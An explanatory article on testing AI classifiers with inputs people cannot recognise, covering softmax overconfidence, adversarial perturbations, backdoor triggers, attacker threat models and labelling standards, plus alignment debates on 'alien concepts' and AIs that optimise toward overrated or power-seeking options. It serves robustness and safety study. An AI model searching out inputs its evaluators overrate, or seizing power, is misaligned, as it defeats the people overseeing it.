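# Testing AI models on inputs that humans cannot recognise, and whether it matters for safety

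## What an unrecognisable input is

An unrecognisable input to an AI model is one in which people, given time, see no object or meaning relevant to the model's task. The usual example is television static for a model that classifies photographs, or a string of random characters for a model that processes text. A trained model still answers such inputs, often confidently, and researchers disagree over whether a safety evaluation has to take those answers into account. Most of the research, and most of its vocabulary, comes from work on images.

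### From pixels to a class

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits long used to test classifiers, the classes are the digits 0 to 9. Each MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The classifier, usually a neural network, applies layers of multiplications, additions and other simple operations to these 784 numbers and outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled images and gradually adjusts the network's multipliers so that the right class tends to get the highest logit.

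Logits can be any size, positive or negative. Most classifiers turn them into probabilities with a formula by the name of softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_i is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and ships produces the logits 8, 3 and 1. Softmax gives 99.2% for cat, 0.7% for dog and 0.1% for ship. The classifier's answer is "cat", and 99.2% is its confidence, the probability of the class it chooses. Now take the logits −2, −7 and −9. The probabilities come out exactly the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If all three scores were low because the image looked like nothing in particular, the confidence would not show it. (With only two classes a single logit is enough. A positive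 value stands for one class and a negative value for the other, and confidence grows with the distance from zero.)

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, make this point about softmax in general. The probabilities must add up to one, so the classifier has to divide them among the classes it has, even when none of them fits. A better network does not fix this. They tested a classifier on photographs of 50 aircraft types it had learned and 50 it had not. When they replaced an older image-processing network with a stronger one, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among photographs of unlearned types given at least 90% confidence, the share that the system accepted as a known type also rose, from 48% to 87%.

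The classifier's arithmetic does not test whether the 784 numbers form a picture. Static goes through the same layers as a handwritten 7 and is assigned a class, unless the designers have given the classifier a way to abstain, meaning to reject every class. The simplest way is a threshold. In *SmoothOperator* (2026), the system computes a second score for how strongly an input seems to belong to any known class. If the score is at or above a set value, the system outputs the most likely class; otherwise it outputs "unknown". Often the second score is just the classifier's confidence. This works only if unknown inputs receive low probabilities, an assumption that *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) states explicitly.

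Another remedy is to drop softmax and give each class its own yes-or-no output, so that every class can score near zero at once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They tested an MNIST classifier on 10,000 samples of random noise and counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 50%. The softmax version erred on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its errors. With separate outputs, the error rate fell to 68%. The forced choice among classes therefore explains some of the errors, but most remain without it.

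### The size of the input space

The input space is the set of all inputs of a given format. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, it has 256^784 members, or about 10^1,888. *OmniInput* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to evaluate models over this whole space, compares that figure with the number of atoms in the universe, about 10^81. The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, roughly one in every 10^1,883 possible images. Collecting more digits would still leave almost all of the space uncovered. Larger formats have even more possible inputs. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, allow about 10^7,398.

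A computer can go through every possible input only in toy cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built one in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* by shrinking images of the digits 0 and 1 to 5-by-5 grids of black or white pixels. There are 2^25 such grids, about 33.6 million.

Almost everything in the full-sized space is noise. Someone who picked each pixel at random could go on for the lifetime of the universe without producing a legible digit. Researchers describe the meaningful remainder as a manifold, which is a smooth surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. It is like a crumpled sheet of paper hanging in an aircraft hangar, where each point in the hangar is a possible image and the points on the paper are the natural images. The sheet takes up almost none of the hangar's volume, and two numbers are enough to locate a point on it, although the hangar has three dimensions.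 A straight line between two points on the paper mostly runs through air. Similarly, *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. An input far from the manifold is called an off-manifold input.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated how many numbers it would take to locate an image on its sheet. They looked at how quickly the number of neighbours around each image grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius brings in four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet, eight times as many in a solid, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. From these growth rates, they estimated 7 to 13 dimensions out of 784 for MNIST, and 26 to 43 out of 150,528 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

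These figures are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to MNIST's images of the digit 1, and most gave between 8 and 15, but one gave 85. Pope and colleagues also note that the manifold idea is controversial, since nobody can be sure that a given collection of images lies on or near such a surface. The exact number matters little here, because even at 85 dimensions the images of the digit 1 would fill a vanishingly small part of the space.

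### Four kinds of input

Four kinds of input are relevant here. Arguments in this field often go wrong because the term "out-of-distribution" can refer to three of them.

Ordinary test images, such as a handwritten 4 that the developers kept back from training, come from the same source as the training data. People labelled the 4 when they built the collection.

Perturbed images are recognisable images with an adversarial perturbation, a small change that alters the model's answer but normally not a person's. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gives an example from earlier work, in which a change too slight to see made a network label a photograph of a lion "library".

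People can recognise images from outside a classifier's classes, but the classifier has no label for what they show. *OmniInput* gave digit classifiers pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format as the digit images, in which anyone can recognise a shoe.

Unrecognisable images show nothing a person could name. Examples include random static and many of the fooling images Nguyen and colleagues produced in 2014 by searching for pictures that a network would confidently assign to a familiar class. Goodfellow and colleagues use an older term, "rubbish class", for degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories.

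An out-of-distribution input is one that comes from a different source than the training data, whether or not people can recognise it. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes covariate shift, where the images change but the classes and the labelling rule stay the same, from semantic shift, where the images show new classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, places adversarial examples under covariate shift and holds that the model should make no prediction under semantic shift. Static fits neither category well, because it belongs to no existing class and is not a new class with a name of its own. Researchers can stipulate that it counts as semantic shift, and many in effect do. But a model should make no prediction for a shoe because the right answer, "shoe", is missing from its list of classes, and static has no right answer of that sort.

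The same difference appears in how researchers label perturbed images. An attack starts with an image x whose correct class c is known. It then looks for a change δ that makes the model rate a class other than c as most likely for x + δ, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed small amount. The altered image keeps the label c, so nobody has to look at it to mark the model's answer wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this by arguing that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change too small for the camera or file format to register. They describe training on perturbed images as using a rule of thumb that "copies labels from nearby points" instead of a human labeller.

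The rule can fail even there. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked an unusually robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horses and trucks. They then showed people the images that had fooled it. From this small test they estimated that the original label no longer suited roughly 10% of the attacked images, so a person who answered sensibly would be marked wrong on those.

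Static is made by setting each pixel at random, so there is no original input x and no label c to copy. The two cases blend into each other, though. If someone keeps adding noise to a photograph of a lion until nobody can make out the animal, the label "lion" stops applying at some point, but no formula gives that point. Past it, a label has to come from a person's judgement of the image itself or from a convention set in advance.

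### Precision, recall and robust accuracy

Researchers measure errors on these inputs in several ways, and how much unrecognisable images count depends on the measure. For a model that only detects whether an image shows the digit 1, precision is the share of the images it labels as 1s that are 1s, and recall is the share of the actual 1s that it finds. If a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 of them 1s, and the model labels 120 as 1s, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%.

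Then someone adds a million images of static to the test, and the model labels 10,000 of them as 1s. Recall stays at 90%, since the static contains no 1s to miss, but precision drops to 90/10,120, which is under 1%. The model hasn't changed, and it classified 99% of the static correctly. Whether 75% or 1% describes it better depends on whether static belongs in the test, and in what proportion. *OmniInput* gives every possible image equal weight, so in practice the noise determines the precision.

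Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and that no permitted perturbation can make it misclassify. Since nobody can try every perturbation, researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains that the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might succeed on more images. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is a change of 8 steps up or down on the 255-step scale of each pixel value. Under this limit, a standard network tested in that paper had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the catalogue examined in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

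However, we can learn very little from a high robust accuracy about how a model handles static. A limit of 8 steps either way leaves at most 17 possible values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Together, the permitted neighbourhoods of all 10,000 test images cover less than one part in 10^3,600 of the input space, and each is centred on a recognisable photograph.

### Three questions

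Liu, Wang and colleagues open *OmniInput* by claiming that a safe and reliable model should make reasonable predictions on all possible inputs, including uninformative ones. Others reply that unrecognisable inputs hardly ever reach a working system. The claim's proponents have also shifted their position. The 2025 journal version of *OmniInput*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, extends the method to language models and describes the input space as "internet-scale data", which suggests a far smaller set than every possible grid of pixels.

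If unrecognisable inputs do matter, abstaining is the obvious candidate for the right answer. A classifier that cannot abstain can at best spread its probability evenly over the classes, while a yes-or-no detector can answer no.

Every measure above requires a label for each input it counts. Human annotators would have to supply these labels for unrecognisable images, but by definition they see nothing in those images that is relevant to the task.

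## Arguments for and against testing every possible input

Liu and colleagues made the fullest case for testing every input in December 2023, in the first version of *OmniInput*. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A deployed model may receive any input that its format allows.
2. A test set covers a tiny part of the input space, and people chose that part.
3. Some dangerous inputs look like noise. One example is a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a model give an answer of an attacker's choosing because the attacker tampered with its training. Such patterns could cause accidents.
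4. An evaluation should therefore cover the whole input space and give every input equal weight.

The rule of equal weight comes from statistical physics, where it is known as the principle of equal a priori probabilities. A physicist who knows only the energy of a sealed box of gas treats every arrangement of the molecules with that energy as equally likely. Liu and colleagues give every grid of pixels equal weight because, they argue, an evaluator without prior knowledge has no reason to favour one input over another. They also distrust ready-made test sets. When they scored the same models on different sets, the rankings changed, so the choice of test set may determine which model ranks first.

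### What equal weights measure

A test set is certainly tiny next to the input space, and a model that the public can reach may indeed receive anything. But it doesn't follow that all inputs are equally likely, and evaluators usually know a good deal about what will arrive. A digit reader in a post office mostly sees envelopes. Engineers usually take this into account by multiplying probability by harm:

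expected harm = Σ p(x) · h(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system receives input x, h(x) is the harm its answer would cause, and the sum runs over all inputs. Equal weighting sets p(x) to the same value everywhere and counts every mistake as equally harmful. Since nearly every grid of pixels is static, the result is effectively the error rate on static.

A random grid also differs from the static that faulty equipment tends to produce. In a random grid of 784 pixels, bright and dark pixels largely cancel out, so the average brightness stays close to the midpoint of 127.5, with a standard deviation of 73.9/√784, or 2.6. Fewer than one grid in a million averages below 114 or above 141. Weighting all grids equally therefore gives practically no weight to the black frames from a camera with its lens cap on or the white frames from one pointed at the sun.

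Backdoor triggers also have almost no effect on a score that weights every possible input equally. If a trigger is a fixed 4-by-4 pattern in the corner of an image, and each of its 16 pixels can take 256 values, then only one image in 256^16, or about 3 × 10^38, contains it. A model with this backdoor would get almost exactly the same score as an otherwise identical model without it. The danger of backdoors is a good reason to search for triggers, but it doesn't justify weighting all inputs equally.

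The weights also depend on how a computer stores the image. A grid of pixels and a compressed file can hold the same handwritten 7, but a random compressed file, once opened, looks different from random pixels. Weighting all files equally would therefore give a different score from weighting all grids equally, and the principle doesn't determine which to use.

*Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, a later version of *OmniInput* for language models, keeps the principle but scores only text whose output values fall within a preset band. Text below the band is mostly repetitive, and text above it is hard to understand. Liu and colleagues chose the band partly to save annotators' time, but also remark that not all output values are interesting.

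### Rare failures and worst cases

Expected harm has its own weakness, because random testing easily misses rare disasters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests would catch the failure with probability 1 − (1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000, just under 0.1%, so in practice testers could not tell the system from one that never fails. But a thousand cars whose cameras each take 30 pictures a second would together meet such a failure about once every nine hours of driving. An attacker, or a tester who imitates one, searches for the failure deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur by chance.

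The worst-case argument for testing every input is that one confident mistake can be catastrophic, and an adversary gets to pick the input. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato and colleagues (2018) distinguish a model's expected risk, its average loss, from its worst-case risk, its greatest loss on any input. They want both to be low, and they study resistance to attacks as a more tractable stand-in for the worst case. The argument can also apply without an adversary. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose worst-case behaviour is worth knowing even if nobody is trying to make it crash.

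The worst-case argument supports searching the input space rather than averaging over it. But worst-case risk over the whole space hardly distinguishes one classifier from another, because a classifier gets the worst possible score if it gives a confident wrong answer to a single grid of pixels, and nearly all ordinary classifiers do. Researchers therefore limit what the attacker may submit. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes worst-case robustness as the strongest security guarantee available, but only within a threat model, a stated set of things the attacker can do.

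### What attackers can do and want

Attackers can choose inputs that rarely occur naturally, so the rarity of static does not matter if someone can profit from sending it to a classifier. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* what real attackers can send and what they gain by it, and sorted attackers by the inputs available to them.

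| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes nobody can detect | They found no convincing real case |
| A given image with any changes that keep its content | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that has to get past both a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
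| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Static is useful mainly to the phone thief in the last row. People who pay to watch boxing want to see the boxers, and guards would notice a visitor whose face was hidden by static. The thief doesn't have these constraints, but the input must still get through the phone's camera and depth sensor.

Even an attacker who could use a strange input often has an easier option. Many papers justified their work with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is simpler to knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. This works on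 any classifier that makes errors, and a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes the attack easier. People with no apparent expertise fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, with pictures such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

The paper's main text argues that if nobody knows the attacker's goals and limits, a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. The idea behind *OmniInput* is similar, but this paper's volume includes only inputs the attacker is allowed to submit. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate subsection, arguing that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant and that security depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other models.

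His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would hurt the classifier, then moves every pixel by the same small step in the harmful direction. The attack produces exactly one altered image from each original. Together, the altered images have zero volume, yet most undefended classifiers get them wrong.

Goodfellow would instead approximate the conditions in which a model will work, including how often an attacker is present. Suppose that is a fraction a of the time, and that a defence gains G in accuracy under attack and loses L otherwise. It pays off when

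a · G > (1 − a) · L

For one defence in the paper, the break-even point was a = 7.1%. By this formula, it gained about 13 times as much under attack as it lost when there was no attack. Another defended model was more robust than the undefended one and more accurate on ordinary images than the model with the first defence, but it was not the best choice at any value of a.

### Limits of exhaustive testing

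*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes testing a model on every possible input as ideal but intractable. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). *OmniInput* avoids testing every input by sampling. But sampling does not solve another problem that the 2024 paper raises, which is that whether an output is harmful may be unclear or depend on the context. Evaluators therefore focus their searches on regions of the input space that they consider worrying.

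Research on adversarial perturbations shows how hard even a much smaller task than testing every input can be. Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced small perturbations as a toy problem with answers that are easy to mark, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had concluded that the best solutions seemed not to. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many proposed defences, said in a talk quoted by Willison (2024) that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame badly chosen research objectives and call for simpler ones that are easier to measure.

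Some researchers would narrow the range of test inputs further. Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image "invalid" if people misread it too, and argue for attacks that take validity into account. The test would then exclude images that nobody can identify, whereas *OmniInput* would count them.

According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), robustness on all possible inputs may not always be necessary, and the more practical goal is to predict where a system will work and use it only there. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One does worse as roads get more winding, so a passenger can judge from a map whether to use it. Another's performance depends on fog. Two others fail in no simple pattern. The first two are safer to use because their failures are easier to foresee.

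Equipment doesn't always keep inputs within such limits, because cables come loose and files get corrupted. A faulty camera that takes 30 pictures a second can deliver 108,000 bad images in an hour. A digit reader doesn't have to handle them if another part of the machine detects the fault and rejects the images, but then someone has to test that part on static. Testing a few realistic kinds of fault may be enough.

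### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a classifier that opens its office gate when an employee stands in front of the camera. Classifier A makes mistakes on 2% of faces but accepts one static image in 100,000. Classifier B makes mistakes on 0.5% of faces but accepts one static image in 20. On an ordinary day the camera sends 10,000 pictures of faces and, because of a loose cable, 10 of static. A mistake on a face does 1 unit of harm, say a minute of a guard's time, and opening the gate to static does 100 units. All these numbers are invented.

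| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with equal weights | 0.001% | 5% |
| Daily harm from faces | 10,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 200 | 10,000 × 0.005 × 1 = 50 |
| Daily harm from static | 10 × 0.00001 × 100 = 0.01 | 10 × 0.05 × 100 = 50 |
| Total expected harm per day | 200.01 | 100 |

If every input counts equally, the static outweighs the faces and A looks 5,000 times better. But B is the better choice by expected harm, because it causes half as much. This result depends on how much harm each error does. If opening the gate to static did 300 units of harm instead of 100, the two would be about equal.

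An attacker can reverse the ranking again. Suppose someone connects a laptop to the camera cable and sends 100 images of random static. B opens the gate with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and A with probability 0.1%. If a break-in causes a loss of 10,000 units, A becomes the better choice once such attacks happen on more than about 1% of days. A more skilled attacker would search for images that A accepts, and A's low acceptance rate for random static might then offer little protection.

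So a company that knows its costs and its likely attackers can decide how much static matters without giving every grid of pixels equal weight. Both are hard to estimate, especially for a new system whose attackers haven't appeared yet.

### Whether strange failures predict ordinary ones

The diagnostic argument applies even if the model never encounters static in use. The argument is that a model that classifies static as a 1 hasn't learned the shape of a 1, and may go wrong elsewhere too. Liu and colleagues reasoned this way about a small network that classified 97.87% of its test images correctly, concluding from the images it accepted that it did not use shapes. Zack Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, worries more generally that people may think they have trained a model to recognise birds when it has learned a "squiggly alien set" of images, which includes many obvious non-birds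 and excludes many obvious birds. That would be a gap in our understanding even if nobody ever attacked the model.

A classifier can indeed score well without learning shapes. Checking for ink in the middle of the image is nearly enough to tell a 0 from a 1, and a model that did only this would confidently label static with a bright centre as a 1. But Liu and colleagues give a fairly benign explanation for such errors in their later paper. Training teaches a classifier how probable each class is, given an input from the training distribution, but not how probable the input itself is. Its mistakes on static may therefore reveal little about how it handles digits. Evaluators who suspect that it relies on ink in the middle can test this more directly with legible 0s that have a blot in the centre.

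The diagnostic argument therefore depends on whether failures on strange inputs predict failures that matter. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about this for years. Their examples have mostly been adversarial perturbations and odd chatbot behaviour rather than static.

In *Reasons not to trust AI* (2026), AI safety researcher David Krueger treats adversarial inputs as a main piece of evidence that AI systems have "alien concepts". If they do, passing a test is weaker evidence of an AI's ability than of a person's. Someone who passes the bar exam probably has other abilities that a lawyer needs, but we can't infer the same about a model. A reader asked whether differences in how models process images might explain failures on these inputs just as well, which would be less worrying. The reply called this a good point but cited no research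 that addresses it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI built with current methods would destroy humanity. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the book's online supplement, they cite a wider range of odd AI behaviour, such as conversations between language models that turn into gibberish. They say such behaviour is to be expected if training gives AIs alien drives.

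Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that alien concepts need not be fatal. An image model can classify cats well enough for real use without matching human judgement in every case or resisting every adversarial example. By analogy, an AI's motivations need to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, so strange behaviour on some possible input does not by itself make the AI unsafe. He concedes that alien motivations make it harder to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. This is a problem because developers have to decide in advance which inputs matter. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) warns that safety training will always fail to cover some unanticipated inputs.

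Better training might eliminate the failures. In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Yudkowsky predicted that networks would keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, however much computing power went into training. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought that large enough networks with enough data could probably learn to resist adversarial perturbations. Davis thought in 2024 that the evidence was starting to support Christiano's view, because attacks on specially trained networks had begun to change what people saw in the images too. But those attacks started from recognisable images. A commenter on the essay objected that such training needs correct labels, and that copying them from nearby images doesn't work for arbitrary inputs.

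*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, also disputes the common assumption that systems will become robust on their own as they become more capable. It cites game-playing programs that play far better than people but are still highly vulnerable to attack. *Safetywashing* (2024) treats general arguments on either side as unhelpful and instead measures how robustness scores relate to general capability. The relationship differed between older image tests and tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training.

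Strange inputs matter most if an AI system searches for them itself. Davis describes a system that judges actions with a learned function, which may be right about almost every ordinary action. But if the system searches an enormous number of possible actions for the one with the highest score, it will tend to find those that the function overrates, much as an attacker would. The natural rarity of such inputs then gives no protection. Carlsmith accepts a similar point about AIs that optimise extremely hard for slightly wrong goals. He proposes avoiding such AIs and building systems that follow instructions and reject options for seizing power, where he thinks small errors are easier to survive.

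## What counts as a correct answer for an unrecognisable input

To mark a model's answer to random static as right or wrong, an evaluator needs a standard for the right answer. A person with plenty of time to look at a 28-by-28-pixel image of static can't say which digit it shows. But if asked whether it is clearly a 1, the same person can immediately say no and expect everyone else to agree.

Even if static has no correct label, people can still rule out wrong ones. If a model labels static as the digit 1 with 99% confidence, they can reject that answer without having a better one, much as a doctor can rule out a fracture without knowing why a wrist hurts.

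Static should be judged "clearly not a 1", though, rather than just "not clearly a 1". The weaker judgement also fits a badly smudged 1, and a model that gives the smudge a 60% chance of being a 1 hasn't made an obvious mistake.

### Six standards for the same image

The table applies six possible standards to the static, for a classifier of the digits 0 to 9.

| Standard | Right answer for static | What people have to supply |
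|---|---|---|
| The class people would name | There is none | One digit per image |
| "None of these", or abstention | Abstain | One digit or "none" |
| A graded score for one class | Near 0 for "is this a 1?" | A number from 0 to 1 |
| The spread of many people's answers | The same mix that people give | Dozens of answers per image |
| Evenly divided probabilities | 10% for each digit | Nothing |
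| A rule about the action taken | Depends on the machine; a car should slow down | A judgement of what each mistake costs |

The correct answer for an ordinary test image can be a class name. But a person who has to pick a digit for an image of static can only guess, and the guess then looks like any other label in the data.

A "none of these" option removes the need to guess, but it covers several situations at once. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) distinguishes inputs that a classifier may reject because noise prevents an accurate prediction from inputs it may reject because they come from outside the training distribution. A blurred 4, a shoe and a patch of static would all be labelled "none", although a sharper camera would help only with the 4. Annotators could also give their reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected labels, explanations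 and confidence from people who judged whether a statement followed from a text, and then whether it followed from a picture. Even when a person chose the same label both times, the explanation could change.

Letting a classifier abstain also means losing its answers on some ordinary inputs. According to *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), the rejection threshold is commonly set so that the classifier rejects the 5% of ordinary inputs it is most uncertain about. At that threshold, a post office's classifier would reject 500 of every 10,000 ordinary envelopes.

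Liu and colleagues had evaluators score sampled images from 0 to 1, a scale that can express both a firm no and a doubt. But a score of 0.5 may mean that the image half resembles the digit 1 or that the annotator has no idea. Averaging loses more information, because ten people who all answer 0.1 produce the same average as nine who answer 0 and one who answers 1. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (2025) uses data in which ten people each answer a question about an image and separately state whether they are confident in their answer ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). On a form like that, someone could answer "not a 1" for the static and mark "yes" for confidence.

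Using the whole spread of people's answers avoids averaging, but the result depends heavily on the options they have. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, measured disagreement by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Here p_i is the share of people who choose class i, and K is the number of classes. If people have to choose a digit for the static and their guesses are spread evenly across all ten, H is 1, the maximum, which means complete disagreement. If the form also offers "none of these" and everyone ticks it, H is 0, which means complete agreement.

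Singh and Pakrashi used CIFAR-10H, in which 51 people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and could not answer "none". On 50.4% of the photographs, people disagreed with each other while all eight models in the study gave the same answer. This figure probably exaggerates the gap, because 51 people are less likely to be unanimous than eight models. If each person and each model independently made mistakes on 1% of images, all 51 people would be right on 60% of them and all eight models on 92%. But the correlations between people's disagreement and the models' uncertainty, which don't depend on unanimity, were also modest, from 0.24 to 0.55 over two datasets. Matching the spread of people's answers is therefore a demanding standard even for photographs that most people can recognise.

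Treating evenly divided probabilities as the correct answer requires no annotators, which helps when testing millions of noise images. But 10% for each digit is also a fair answer to a real digit so smudged that it could be any of the ten. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that being unsure which class applies differs from being unsure whether any class does. A classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane if the plane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. Detectors that use a network's internal features instead of its probabilities have a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, because the network's training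 hadn't required it to learn to tell cats from dogs.

An even split also depends on the list of classes. It gives the static a 10% chance of being a 1 if there are ten digits to choose from, but 50% if the model only answers "1" or "not a 1". In either case, people would firmly say that it isn't a 1. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, concluded that a classifier trained to split its probabilities evenly can still be arbitrarily confident far from its training data, and recommended a separate "reject" class. Li and colleagues later argued that an extra class for unseen inputs leaves the basic mismatch in place.

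If the correct answer is defined as an action, nobody has to label the image. A car that receives static should slow down, and a digit reader in a post office should pass an illegible envelope to a clerk. This kind of test reveals little about perception, though, because a car that mistakes static for a pedestrian also slows down and passes. The right action also depends on the situation, since braking hard for every bad frame on a motorway would endanger the cars behind.

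### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that allowed any image as an attack but counted only those on which human judges fully agreed. The goal was a model that never makes a confident mistake. The paper gives the example of a home assistant that interprets its owner's speech as a request to text someone a sensitive message. If the assistant has low confidence in the name, it can ask for confirmation, but if it is confident and wrong, it sends the message to the wrong person.

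Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get the complete model, including its code, and could upload any pictures they liked, up to ten a day per team. At least three judges would look at each picture and answer separately whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle. For each question they could choose "definitely yes", "definitely no" or one of two unsure answers in between. "Definitely" meant that they were confident no other judge would say the opposite.

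A picture counted only if every judge answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The bird or bicycle also had to be in full view and fill at least half the picture. It had to be real, so a painting or a toy didn't qualify. The attacker won if the model assigned such a picture to the wrong class instead of abstaining.

People can tell that static shows neither a bird nor a bicycle, and the questionnaire would presumably record this as two firm noes. The rules would then discard the picture because neither class got a firm yes, so a model could call static a bicycle with complete confidence and still not be beaten. The contest could have counted such answers by defining a mistake as naming a class that every judge has firmly ruled out. Brown and colleagues instead defined it as naming one class when every judge names the other. This definition suits a contest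 for money, since few people will dispute a clear photograph of a bird, but it means that no unrecognisable input can break a defence.

A model that always abstained would never make a confident mistake, so defenders also had to do well on a private set of clean images. The paper's main text sets the threshold at 80% accuracy, but a stricter rule in an appendix requires perfect accuracy on 80% of the images, so the model may abstain on at most a fifth of them. There was no limit on abstaining on attacks. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks after the organisers or its own team had offered a prize for breaking it.

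Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited entries in September 2018, beginning with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that rotated and shifted the image. The leaderboard on the contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives accuracy on the 80% of images that each model was most confident about. An ordinary ImageNet network from Google Brain got 100% of clean images right but only 1.6% and 4% of those altered by the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% in every column.

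A perfect warm-up score did not show that a defence would withstand attackers who adapted to it. Brown and colleagues had written a defence of a few lines that completely stopped both pixel attacks. It added random noise to the image and reported only yes or no for each class, so the attacks had no probabilities to guide them. Brown and colleagues called it uninteresting because an attacker who knew about it could adapt, and the full contest was supposed to allow that.

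The full contest apparently never opened. In April 2020 the organisers were still checking the winning entry and preparing the launch, according to a status note on a copy of the code page kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing of the project updated in December 2025, dates the last change to the code to 17 September 2020.

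### VisAlign

*VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) treats abstention as the right answer for a large part of its test. The model has to recognise ten kinds of mammal, including tigers, zebras, elephants and humans, and the 900 test images fall into three groups.

| Group | Images | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must-classify | 300: ordinary photographs, animals in odd places, photographs with adversarial perturbations | The animal |
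| Must-abstain | 400: other objects and animals, hybrids of two animals, close relatives such as donkeys, drawings and sculptures | Abstain |
| Uncertain | 200: photographs cropped or corrupted to varying degrees | The mix of answers from 134 people |

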